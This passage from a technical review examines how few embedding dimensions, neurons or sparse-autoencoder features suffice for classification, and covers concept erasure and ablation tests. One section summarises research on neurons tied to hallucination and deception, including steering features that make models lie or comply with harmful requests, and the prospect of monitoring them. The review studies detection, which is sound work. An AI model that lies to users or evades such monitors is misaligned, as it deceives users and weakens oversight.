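Instead of shortening a finished embedding, researchers can train a model to fit the information into a short one, as in the comparison of lengths for astronomical sources in *Data-driven characterisation of variable source light curves with multimodal representation learning*. Each model there learned from two random halves of the observations of a source, with a loss that has three parts. One part pulls the embeddings of the two halves together, and another keeps every dimension varying between sources. The third discourages dimensions from repeating each other by penalising the covariance C between each pair:

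(1/d) × (sum of C² over all pairs of different dimensions),

where d is the length of the embedding.

The researchers compared their chosen 64-dimensional embedding with eight properties of the observations. Each property correlated most strongly with a different dimension, so the properties are not all concentrated in the same few dimensions. The strongest correlation was 0.80, for the size of the brightness changes, while the period's was only 0.48. But each property could also correlate with other dimensions, so a random subset might still contain much of the information. In the image networks, a similar penalty barely changed how well random subsets worked.

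A longer embedding is most useful when it adds new information. The researchers trained separate 64-dimensional models on observations in three colours of light. The best single model reached 76.1% balanced accuracy, the best pair 84.8%, and all three together 86.1%. A pair has 128 dimensions, as did the single-colour model that reached 77.4% in their comparison of embedding lengths. The two tests used different sets of sources, so the comparison is rough, but the gap suggests that adding another colour helps much more than adding dimensions for the same colour.

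### When a selected subset is special

For gte-Qwen2, eight dimensions chosen at random from the 3,584 are enough to pass the classification threshold. A study that ranked all the dimensions could publish a correct list of eight that are enough, but labelling those eight as specialized for sentiment would reflect the ranking more than the encoder.

The count could still be useful, because a user who wants a shorter embedding only needs to know that eight dimensions are enough. To show that the choice of dimensions also matters, a study should report how many the classifier needs when they are chosen by rank and how many it needs on average when they are chosen at random. If it needs eight ranked dimensions but 40 random ones, the ranking has identified dimensions that are unusually useful for the task, whereas if it needs eight either way, the ranking has not.

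This comparison also depends on the threshold. In most of the text encoders, a random half of the dimensions meets a 95% threshold for classification but not a 98% one. A ranked subset could therefore look no better than a random one at 95% but better at 98%, so the study should compare them at several thresholds.

A selected subset can outperform every random subset it is tested against without being the only good one. A 64-dimensional embedding has about 4.4 billion subsets of eight dimensions. If one in 10,000 of them were as good as the selected subset, there would be more than 440,000 equally good alternatives, but a test of 100 random subsets would have only about a 1% chance of finding one.

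## Sparse probes in language models

To find the smallest set of neurons that identifies a property in a language model, researchers often use k-sparse probes, linear classifiers that use at most k neurons. They usually rank the neurons in a layer, train a probe on the top k and plot its performance against k. If the curve starts near its highest point, one neuron identifies the property almost as well as a larger set. If it climbs slowly, either the information is spread across many neurons or the ranking missed the best ones.

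Gurnee and colleagues plotted such curves in 2023 for more than 100 properties, including the language of a passage, the part of speech of a word and the occupation of a named person. They used seven models from the Pythia family, all small by current standards, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They measured each neuron's value immediately after the activation function, where the axes have a special role.

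### Comparing selection methods

Gurnee and colleagues tested several ways of choosing the k neurons. The table shows the F1 score on new text, averaged over models and properties, with the best layer for each.

| Selection method | 1 neuron | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
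| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Weights of a larger probe | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal search | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The best single neuron did better than eight random ones, so the choice of neurons matters much more here than in the text encoders that classify well with random dimensions. The ranking method matters little. Ranking neurons by the difference between their two class averages takes a fraction of a second and comes within two points of the best result.

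With eight neurons, the optimal search did slightly worse than a ranking by the weights of a larger probe. The search's guarantee covers only the training error of one type of classifier, not F1 on new text. It also considered only the 50 neurons with the largest difference between class averages. Those 50 can form about 537 million sets of eight, and the search often reached its one-minute limit before proving that it had found the best set.

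### When one neuron is enough

Some properties of a whole passage seem to have their own neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found one that is active on French text and almost nothing else, and another that responds to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Setting a single French neuron to zero raised the smallest model's prediction error on French text by 8% on average and barely affected other languages. In the largest model, the increase was only 0.2%. A probe may therefore be able to recognise French from one neuron even when the model hardly depends on that neuron.

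Two-word phrases gave a different result. The researchers looked for neurons that respond to "social security" but not to either word in other combinations, and did the same for 20 more phrases. Many single neurons made this distinction almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. The sum of three neurons' activations still separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the sample, because other phrases rarely activated all three strongly. The classifier therefore needed three neurons instead of one when the other text was more varied.

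Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as superposition. Phrases suit superposition because only one can occur at a given position, so they don't interfere with each other. But needing three neurons doesn't prove superposition. A probe for living female footballers might also need three neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing football, and each could have a clear meaning.

A high score can give the wrong idea of what a neuron responds to. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity. Most of the rest came from section headings, which were too rare in the random comparison text to lower the score.

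Probes needed fewer neurons on average in larger models. The number fell for programming languages and facts about people, but stayed about the same for parts of speech and two-word phrases. It can also rise, because a larger model may replace one neuron for words in capitals with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for capitals would then need all of these neurons, even though the larger model makes finer distinctions.

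### Small sets in BERT and XLNet

In 2020, Dalvi and colleagues searched whole models for small sets of neurons. BERT and XLNet, two early language models, each have 9,984 neurons by their count, in 13 layers of 768. The researchers ranked the neurons for each task and recorded how many of the top ones were needed to keep 97% of full performance.

The minimal sets had between 280 and 750 neurons for tasks that label every word, such as identifying parts of speech, and between 10 and 400 for tasks that judge a whole sentence or pair of sentences. Ten neurons in BERT were enough for a classifier to detect whether two questions mean the same thing.

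Fine-tuning probably explains much of this difference. Dalvi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on each sentence task before looking for neurons, but used the original models for the word tasks. A fine-tuned model can do most of the classification itself and encode the answer in a few neurons. Giving a text encoder an instruction can have a similar effect.

They also showed that many neurons are interchangeable. They grouped neurons with strongly correlated values and kept one from each group at random. In BERT, this removed 85% of the neurons without lowering average accuracy across the tasks. They say they extract only one minimal set per task and count all other neurons as redundant or irrelevant, without separating the two.

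### A good ranking or a good classifier?

Researchers often judge a ranking of neurons by how well a classifier does with the top k. Antverg and Belinkov showed that this can confuse the quality of the ranking with that of the classifier. They studied grammatical properties such as tense and gender in multilingual BERT, across 156 combinations of language, property and layer.

The researchers used two classifiers, a linear one and one that assumed each neuron's values follow a bell curve within each class. Each classifier produced a ranking of the neurons, and the researchers made a third ranking from the differences between class averages. They tested both classifiers with all three rankings, the reverse of each, and a random order.

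In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as expected. In the rest, one classifier did better with neurons from a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own top neurons. Testing each classifier only with its own ranking would have made the better-performing classifier seem to have found better neurons.

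Part of the bell-curve classifier's advantage came from memorising words. When Antverg and Belinkov gave words random labels, it learned the labels more easily than the linear classifier did. Testing different rankings of the dimensions with the same classifier compares them more fairly. With small sets of dimensions, the linear classifier did better with the bell-curve classifier's ranking than with its own.

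The ranking by class averages usually did worse than the others in these tests, but it was best at finding neurons that the model uses. To measure this, the researchers shifted the selected neurons' values towards the average for another gender, number or tense. Shifting 50 neurons for Spanish gender in an early layer made the model predict the right word in the wrong gender 37% of the time.

The same caution applies to the AlphaEarth counts, because Benavides-Martínez and colleagues used tree-based classifiers both to rank the dimensions and to test them. A linear probe might need a different number of dimensions, or do better with different ones.

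### Sparse autoencoders

If the original axes spread a property over many neurons, researchers can look for better axes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations, the values in one of its layers, as a mixture of learned directions called features. It first computes a strength z for each feature and sets most of these strengths to zero. It then rebuilds the activation as

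b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where b is a constant vector and each d is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the directions until the rebuilt activation is close to the original. For the language model GPT-2, Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs that turn 768 coordinates into 3,072 features, of which at most 64 are active for any token.

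The training procedure optimizes for directions that let a few features describe each input, so small subsets of those features are likely to do well. As with principal components, computing even one feature may require all 768 original coordinates, so the number of features a classifier needs is not comparable with the number of coordinates it needs.

A linear two-class probe always needs only one direction if the researcher can use the labels to choose it. SAE training doesn't use labels, so finding an SAE feature that matches a class is more informative than finding such a direction. But an SAE may have a million features, and some will match a small dataset by luck. If an SAE had 131,000 features that were independent, normally distributed noise, the best feature on 32 training examples, half of them in the class, would typically reach an AUC of about 0.92. (AUC is the probability that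 a classifier scores a random member of the class above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.) On 1,024 examples, the best feature would reach only about 0.58. Testing on new examples therefore matters most when the feature was chosen using few examples.

### SAE features against ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether these features make better probes. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They ran most experiments on the language model Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

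For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 SAE features whose averages differed most between the classes and trained a linear probe on them. They also applied five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, to the activations themselves. They chose the best method using validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data, once with only the ordinary methods available and once with the SAE probes added.

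With plenty of balanced data, the selection procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes to the candidates slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, where a few meaningful features might keep a probe from learning noise. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and changed up to half of the labels at random. The SAE probes did not improve the average result in any of these conditions. On eight datasets whose test examples differed systematically from the training examples, they often did worse than logistic regression.

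One of these eight shows how a minimal subset of one feature can mislead. A single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase. One feature was enough for the English dataset, but it represented the English words more than the idea of a living room.

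Another feature distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. The small subset was useful here because it exposed this flaw in the data. Kantamneni and colleagues also traced the flaw with ordinary logistic regression, by looking at the tokens it scored highest.

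### Accuracy with 1, 20 and 100 features

Delisle and Tan measured how classification accuracy grows with the number of SAE features used, in eight language models. They used two tasks on the sentiment of reviews, one on news topics and one on emotions. They averaged each feature over the tokens of a text and ranked the features by mutual information with the label. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. Random guessing would give about 35%.

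| Model | 1 feature | 20 features | 100 features | 20 random features | Full activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 47.8 | 80.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 55.6 | 73.7 | 77.8 | 48.0 | 79.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 56.4 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 46.8 | 83.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 59.7 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 45.7 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 45.5 | 86.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 46.7 | 86.2 |
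| Gemma-2-2B | 59.2 | 80.5 | 83.9 | 48.3 | 86.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 47.1 | 86.4 |

Twenty selected features keep between 92% and 94% of the full accuracy. With 100 features, only the three smallest models reach a 98% threshold. These tasks therefore usually need more than 100 features to reach it, even in a basis designed for small subsets.

The selected SAE features beat random ones by 26 to 34 percentage points. The choice of dimensions matters more here than in an ordinary embedding, where a random coordinate usually carries a little information about many classes. A random SAE feature is usually a poor choice because it is inactive on most tokens.

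How a text is converted into a list of numbers also affects the result. When Delisle and Tan used only the last token instead of averaging over tokens, accuracy with 20 features fell by 8 to 18 points.

### Features that change between training runs

Delisle and Tan mainly study whether important SAE features are reproducible. In many language models, a few coordinates take extremely large values on certain tokens. These massive activations can place up to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component. An SAE can reconstruct this component from many combinations of features, so training runs with different random seeds learn different combinations.

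Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's prediction error rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 features had no close match in a second training run, compared with about 27 expected among 50 features drawn at random. The features that ranked as most important were therefore less reproducible than average. In the affected models, removing the first principal component before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of top features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

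Probing accuracy barely changed, however. With 20 features, the SAEs trained without the first component differed from the standard ones by less than one percentage point on average in every model. Two sets of features can therefore support similarly accurate small probes even if many of the features differ. A researcher who wants to name the features for a class should train the SAE several times and check which ones reappear.

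This problem doesn't explain why Kantamneni and colleagues' SAE probes did poorly. Gemma-2-9B, their main model, was one of the least affected, with about 90% of its top features recurring.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

Several recent studies look for small sets of neurons or features connected to false or deceptive answers. If a few neurons reliably indicated such answers, developers could monitor them with little computation. An early attempt by Gurnee and colleagues was discouraging, because their probes for false statements kept improving until they used about 1,024 neurons. At that size, the probe on the best layer was 90% accurate. The researchers suspected that even this probe was detecting the model's reaction to unexpected words rather than falsehood.

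In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead studied errors in models' own answers. They collected six language models' correct and incorrect answers to trivia questions and measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer. They then trained a linear probe with an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the absolute weights and pushes most of them to zero. They called the neurons that kept a positive weight "H-Neurons". Fewer than one in 1,000 neurons qualified, including about 35 of the 348,160 in Gemma-3-4B.

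On new trivia questions, probes on the H-Neurons predicted whether an answer was wrong with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for probes on random sets of the same number of neurons. They also beat the random sets on biomedical questions in every model. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, they did better in five models but worse in Llama-3.1-8B, with 43.1% accuracy against 50.6%. These comparisons show that the H-Neurons are unusually informative, but not how close a probe on them comes to one that uses all the neurons.

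Gao and colleagues also multiplied the H-Neurons' values by factors from 0 to 3 while the models answered. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give in to a user's doubts and obey harmful requests. The researchers attribute the exceptions to pushing the models into states they don't normally reach. They conclude that these neurons promote compliance in general, with hallucination as one result.

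In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They labelled questions more strictly, keeping only those that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none. For Gemma, this produced nine neurons on trivia (AUC 0.81), eight on biomedical questions (0.97) and four on web searches (0.63). Nine is far fewer than the 35 that the original study found for the same model and question set, partly because the number of neurons in both studies depends on the data and the strength of the penalty rather than on a retention threshold.

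The selected neurons were not unique. Of 22 that Cavus and colleagues examined in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the set. With an L1 penalty, the selection between such correlated neurons is almost arbitrary. Suppose two neurons are identical and the probe needs a total weight of 1. The L1 penalty is 1 whether the weight is all on one neuron or split equally between them (0.5 + 0.5). An L2 penalty, which sums the squared weights, is 1 for a single neuron but 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for an equal split, so it spreads the weight. When the researchers switched to L2, at most a quarter of the original neurons were still among the top-ranked ones.

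Resampling the training data also changed which neurons were selected, with an average Jaccard index between 0.45 and 0.69. Two sets of eight neurons with an index of 0.45 share about five. The selections for the trivia and biomedical questions had four neurons in common, far more than chance would produce, but no neuron was selected for all three question sets. A probe trained on any one question set still worked better than chance on the other two, so probes can evidently detect much of the same signal using different small sets of neurons.

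The intervention results were weaker. Setting the nine trivia neurons to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. The researchers regard this as a real effect that suppressing random neurons from the same layers doesn't reproduce, but their table gives 48.2% for the random comparison. If that is the accuracy after suppressing random neurons, the random drop is more than half as large. Surprisingly, suppressing neurons linked to hallucination made answers less accurate. One possible reason is that the scoring counted refusals as wrong, so a more cautious model would lose points. Another is that the selection included neurons with negative weights, which are more active when answers are correct.

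### Features linked to deception

The evidence for small sets is more mixed for deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared probes on SAE features with probes on the original activations of Gemma-2-27B and found that the features did not clearly improve lie detection. They helped some probes, mainly in a setting that pressured the model to cause harm.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) chose SAE features by searching their descriptions for words such as "deception" and "dishonesty", then turned those features up or down. Only one feature could make the model lie on prompts where it was otherwise honest. Suppressing three features together sometimes prevented lying, but it also made the text much less coherent. Even if a description correctly identifies the text that activates a feature, the model may not use that feature when it lies.

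*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) chose features by their connections instead. Transcoders resemble SAEs but predict a block's output from its input. The study found ten main deception features and selected the two with the most connections to the others, which concern secrets and obscured information. It compared steering this pair with steering each of the 28 pairs of the other eight features. The chosen pair scored 100% when turned down and 17.3% when turned up, compared with averages of 45.8% and 3.7% for the other pairs. This comparison is demanding because the control features were also related to deception. It supports the choice of those two from the group of ten, but showing how special the whole group is would require a comparison with random features.

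*Cyclic Ablation* (2025) tested whether deception depends permanently on its highest-scoring SAE features. It removed them, fine-tuned the model on deceptive examples and repeated the cycle. The ability to deceive returned after each removal, while the model's general language ability gradually declined. The fine-tuning used only deceptive text, so the model may have relearned the behaviour from those examples rather than recovered it from information the removal missed.

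## What happens when the selected dimensions are removed

Training a new classifier on the complement, the dimensions outside a minimal subset, shows whether those dimensions also contain enough information to predict the class. The result can differ greatly between subsets of the same size.

Suppose the centres of two classes are 4 standard deviations apart, as in the earlier rotation example, but the difference is spread evenly over ten of the 64 axes. A classifier that uses all the dimensions is 97.7% accurate, and any eight of the ten are enough to reach 98% of that accuracy. If those eight are removed, a new classifier trained on the rest has only two informative dimensions and reaches 81.4%. If the embedding also contained exact copies of all ten, the minimal subset would still have eight dimensions, but a new classifier trained after their removal would reach 97.7%.

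A complement that fails the threshold can therefore still contain a lot of information about the class. Removing eight random dimensions from the embedding without copies would leave accuracy at about 97% on average, so the drop to 81.4% comes from which dimensions were removed, not how many.

Benavides-Martínez and colleagues did not report a complement test for AlphaEarth. Most published removal experiments remove directions instead of coordinates, because a class direction is often spread across many coordinates, and removing a few of them removes only part of the direction.

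### Removing one direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the complement test on directions:

1. Train a linear classifier to recognise the class. Its weights w define a direction.
2. Subtract each embedding's component along that direction, x − (w·x / w·w) w. The classifier now gives every input the same score.
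3. Train a new classifier on the altered embeddings and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

"Null It Out" tested iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on word embeddings. It labelled words as male-biased or female-biased by their position along the direction from "she" to "he", and a linear classifier could tell the two groups apart perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, the classifier's accuracy was 49.3%.

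They also removed ten directions chosen by hand, including the one from "she" to "he" that had defined the labels. A new classifier was still 80.7% accurate, because other directions correlate with the "she" to "he" direction. When they instead removed ten directions found by INLP, accuracy fell to 54.4%.

The number of rounds INLP needs can differ from the number of directions that contain the class. Suppose dimension 1 is a class signal plus noise, and dimension 2 is the same noise alone. The best classifier subtracts dimension 2 from dimension 1. When INLP removes this direction, the sum of the two dimensions is left. The sum still contains the signal, so INLP needs a second round, which removes everything that is left, including the noise, which might have been useful for another task.

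### Erasing a class in one step

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average embedding. With the usual training losses, a linear classifier's average loss is at least as high as it would be if each embedding were replaced by its class average. If the class averages are equal, this replacement makes all the embeddings identical, so the classifier can only make a constant guess.

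Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), first rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. It then removes the directions that separate the class averages and reverses the rescaling. For two classes this amounts to

new x = x − s(x) × δ,

where δ is the difference between the class averages and s(x) is a weighted sum of the coordinates. The weights make the average of s(x) exactly 1 higher in one class than in the other, so the subtraction moves both class averages to the same point. Many weighted sums would do this, and LEACE uses the one that varies least, which changes the embeddings as little as possible.

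In the two-dimensional example, s(x) is dimension 1 minus dimension 2, and LEACE subtracts s(x) from dimension 1 only. Both dimensions then contain the noise but not the class signal.

For K classes, LEACE removes at most K − 1 directions. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 directions, while INLP removed 360 without fully erasing the part-of-speech information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) had already found that one projection along the difference between class averages hides gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changes the rest of the embedding less.

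### What non-linear probes recover

Two classes with equal averages can still differ in other ways. If one class forms a tight cloud and the other a wide ring around it, their averages are the same, but a classifier that uses distance from the centre can separate them. Ravfogel and colleagues found this kind of leftover information in their word embeddings, where a small neural network recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP.

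*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information about an erased attribute LEACE leaves in embeddings of face photographs, using four image encoders with 768 dimensions each and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe for the erased attribute had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. On new photographs, linear probes averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder. Small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903, so most of the information was still there in a form that linear probes can't use.

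A complement test therefore needs a non-linear classifier, such as the tree-based ones in the AlphaEarth study, though even they might miss something.

He and colleagues also show why researchers should look within groups. They erased the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for a collapsed lung, from the embeddings of 19,237 chest X-rays. Among patients with the same diagnosis, classifiers still detected tubes with an AUC of 0.771, so the erased embeddings retained information about tubes beyond the diagnosis. The overall results did not show this, because the best classifiers' AUC across all patients was 0.804, below the 0.886 obtained by knowing only whether the patient had a collapsed lung.

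The erasure also lowered a linear probe's AUC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, because collapsed lungs and the erased property often occur together. A neural network's AUC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Similarly, removing the dimensions for grassland from a satellite embedding might make shrubland harder to recognise, so a complement test should also cover related classes.

Methods that try to remove non-linear information can lower accuracy on other tasks much more. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) looked for projections that give every class the same distribution of embeddings, instead of only the same average. When they kept 150 of the 768 dimensions in BERT embeddings of short biographies, a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% they give for random guessing. Its accuracy at predicting profession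 also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. In Belrose and colleagues' experiment, LEACE lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on professions by only two points.

Erasure destroyed much less other information on tweets balanced so that the writer's dialect was unrelated to the sentiment. On these tweets, two older non-linear methods reduced accuracy at detecting dialect from 88.0% to 53.7%, while accuracy on sentiment fell from 75.8% to 73.9%. The amount of other information that erasure destroys probably depends on how closely that information is connected to the erased class.

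### AlphaEarth without land cover

van der Plas, Bakermans and Athanasiadis (2026), in *NeurEO*, come closest to a complement test of the AlphaEarth embedding. They took embeddings from 100 places in the United Kingdom, each an area of 1.28 by 1.28 kilometres. They then predicted the 64 dimensions from ten variables, which were elevation and the probabilities of nine land-cover classes, and subtracted the predictions.

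On average, the ten variables accounted for 46% of the variance in a dimension. A second version of the analysis removed the ten mixtures of dimensions that correlate most strongly with mixtures of the variables, and these accounted for 60% of the variance. This version is in effect LEACE for ten continuous variables, so it removes the information a linear probe could use but may leave information that a non-linear probe could use.

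The first version needs more caution because it subtracts a prediction calculated from the land-cover map itself. The subtraction can leave a trace of the property it should remove. He and colleagues tested a similar method on the X-rays and found that it made chest tubes easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. The neural network's AUC was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than with the original embeddings, depending on the encoder.

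In both versions, the effective dimensionality, measured by the participation ratio, was higher in the remainder than in the original embedding. Van der Plas and colleagues attribute this to fine detail that the main land-cover patterns had obscured, but removing a few dominant directions raises the ratio whatever is left. For example, if two directions have a variance of 10 and another 20 have a variance of 1, the ratio is 7.3. Removing the first two raises it to 20, even if the rest contain only noise.

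The remainder probably contains more than noise, since maps of it show structure in the landscape. The experiment therefore suggests that much of the embedding describes something other than broad land cover and elevation. Van der Plas and colleagues did not train a classifier on the remainder, so it is unclear whether land cover is still recognisable from it. They present the study as a small proof of concept.

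They also describe one dimension, feature 47, which responds to water and has opposite values at the northern and southern edges of woods. It is not in any of the 11 minimal subsets, whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1, which is further evidence that unselected dimensions can contain information about land cover.

### Whether a model uses what a probe finds

These tests measure what a new classifier can extract. To find out whether the original model uses the information, researchers have to remove it inside the model and see how the model's own output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They used INLP to remove a grammatical property from the last layer, then passed the altered embeddings to BERT's own word-prediction layer without retraining it.

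The control was to remove the same number of random directions. All values in the table are percentages, except for the number of directions. Before any removal, word prediction was about 94% accurate.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
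| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues found that probes could detect the start and end of phrases well above chance, yet removing that information slightly improved word prediction. They also found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the effect of removing the information it detects (p = 0.87), and concluded that high probe accuracy is not evidence that the model uses the information.

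The phrase boundaries support this conclusion better than the correlation does. Probe accuracy was highest for types of name partly because 86.1% of the words have the same label. If we rank the properties by how much more accurate the probe is than always guessing the most common label, the rank correlation with the loss in word prediction is 0.77. With only six properties, this correlation could also be due to chance.

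The input in this test included the word BERT had to predict, which explains the 94% accuracy. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy was 57.7% before any removal. It fell to 56.9% after they removed information about phrase starts and to 56.2% after they removed information about phrase ends. Random removal gave 57.5% and 57.3%, respectively. BERT therefore seems to use phrase boundaries a little when predicting a hidden word from context.

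The large effects in the table are less reliable. BERT's embeddings have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly everything. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the first three tests in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for both grammatical relations and detailed parts of speech, so those results were not evidence that BERT uses either property.

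Removing any of the three properties with LEACE reduced word prediction accuracy more than random removal did. Accuracy fell to 86.8% without grammatical relations, 71.0% without detailed parts of speech and 90.2% without broad ones, compared with about 94% after random removal. BERT uses this information, but depends on it far less than the INLP results suggested.

The size of the effect still depends on the method. Removing grammatical relations by projecting out the differences between class averages lowered word prediction to 79.5%, seven points below the LEACE result, although probes for the property did equally badly after both methods. The larger drop probably occurred because the projection also removed other information. An erasure can also understate how much a model relies on a property if the model can use non-linear information that the erasure leaves behind.

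Belrose and colleagues found that erasing part-of-speech information with LEACE did the most damage in BERT's layer 11, although linear probes recognise parts of speech best in earlier layers. In larger language models, they erased this information from the input to every layer. LLaMA 30B's prediction error rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no measurable effect.

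### Removing single units from image networks

Researchers have also removed individual coordinates from image networks to see whether a unit that responds mainly to one class is important. A unit in these studies is either a single neuron or a filter that the network applies across the whole image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured each unit's preference for a class with

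selectivity = (a − b)/(a + b),

where a is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most and b is its average for all the other classes. A score of 1 means the unit is active for only one class, and 0 means it is equally active for all.

One study set one unit at a time to zero and measured the increase in the network's error. For handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and that increase was only 0.095. For the photographs in CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. The study concluded that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance.

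In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured accuracy separately for each class. They used AlexNet, an early image network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. One of its units responds to beds. Setting that unit to zero lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms.

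A drop of 23 points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, and small gains in other classes can cancel this loss. With 11 equally common classes, the same drop would lower overall accuracy by about two points.

For more than half the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by at least 10 points. The worst of 365 results will look bad partly by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also rotated the layer at random and removed the new axes one at a time. Removing the original units lowered accuracy on particular classes more than removing the rotated axes did, which suggests that this network's axes are special. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, while removing random units had almost no effect.

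In this layer, removing selective units tended to cause the largest losses in single classes. The two studies are therefore compatible, because a unit can be unimportant on average and still be essential to a few classes.

### What this means for specialists

The bed unit also shows that a dimension may specialise in something other than a class. It affects the classification of several kinds of room because beds help the network recognise all of them.

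A stricter definition of a specialist dimension than the AlphaEarth study's would also require that removing the dimension harms its class and no other. Testing this for 64 dimensions and 11 classes would take 704 retrained classifiers in each region, plus 11 baselines. Removing one dimension at a time could still miss a dimension's role if other dimensions nearly duplicate it, so the researcher would also have to remove groups of correlated dimensions together.

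Even if a dimension passes this test, the model may not have needed to learn it. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained image networks with an extra loss term that rewards or penalises selectivity. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy. In a network with 200 classes, a moderate penalty cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. On CIFAR-10, they could make units about 2.5 times less selective with no loss of accuracy, and about 20 times less selective with a loss of about two percentage points.

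The penalty applied only to single units, so the networks might have kept the same selectivity in mixtures of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective mixtures, and the ones they found were also less selective than those in ordinary networks. A network can thus classify well with few highly selective units or mixtures, although a network that has them may still rely on them.

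Specialists may also be useful only during part of training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity matters for learning during the first passes through the training data. Removing units after training can't reveal this.

### Testing use when only the embedding is public

Anyone with labels can run a complement test on a released embedding, because it requires only the vectors and a new classifier. A test of use also requires the parts of the model that take the embedding as input, which are the word-prediction layer in BERT and the decoders used during training in AlphaEarth.

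The AlphaEarth dataset contains the 64 numbers but not the decoders. Someone who downloads it can remove A62 and A64, the two dimensions listed for water, and test whether a new classifier still recognises lakes. They can also set those dimensions to zero in a classifier they have already trained, but that shows only what that classifier relies on.

AlphaEarth's training included predicting a land-cover map of the United States, so its decoders must use some information about land cover. To test whether they rely on the dimensions in the minimal subsets, someone with access to the decoders could replace those dimensions with their averages and measure how much each prediction worsens, compared with replacing random dimensions.
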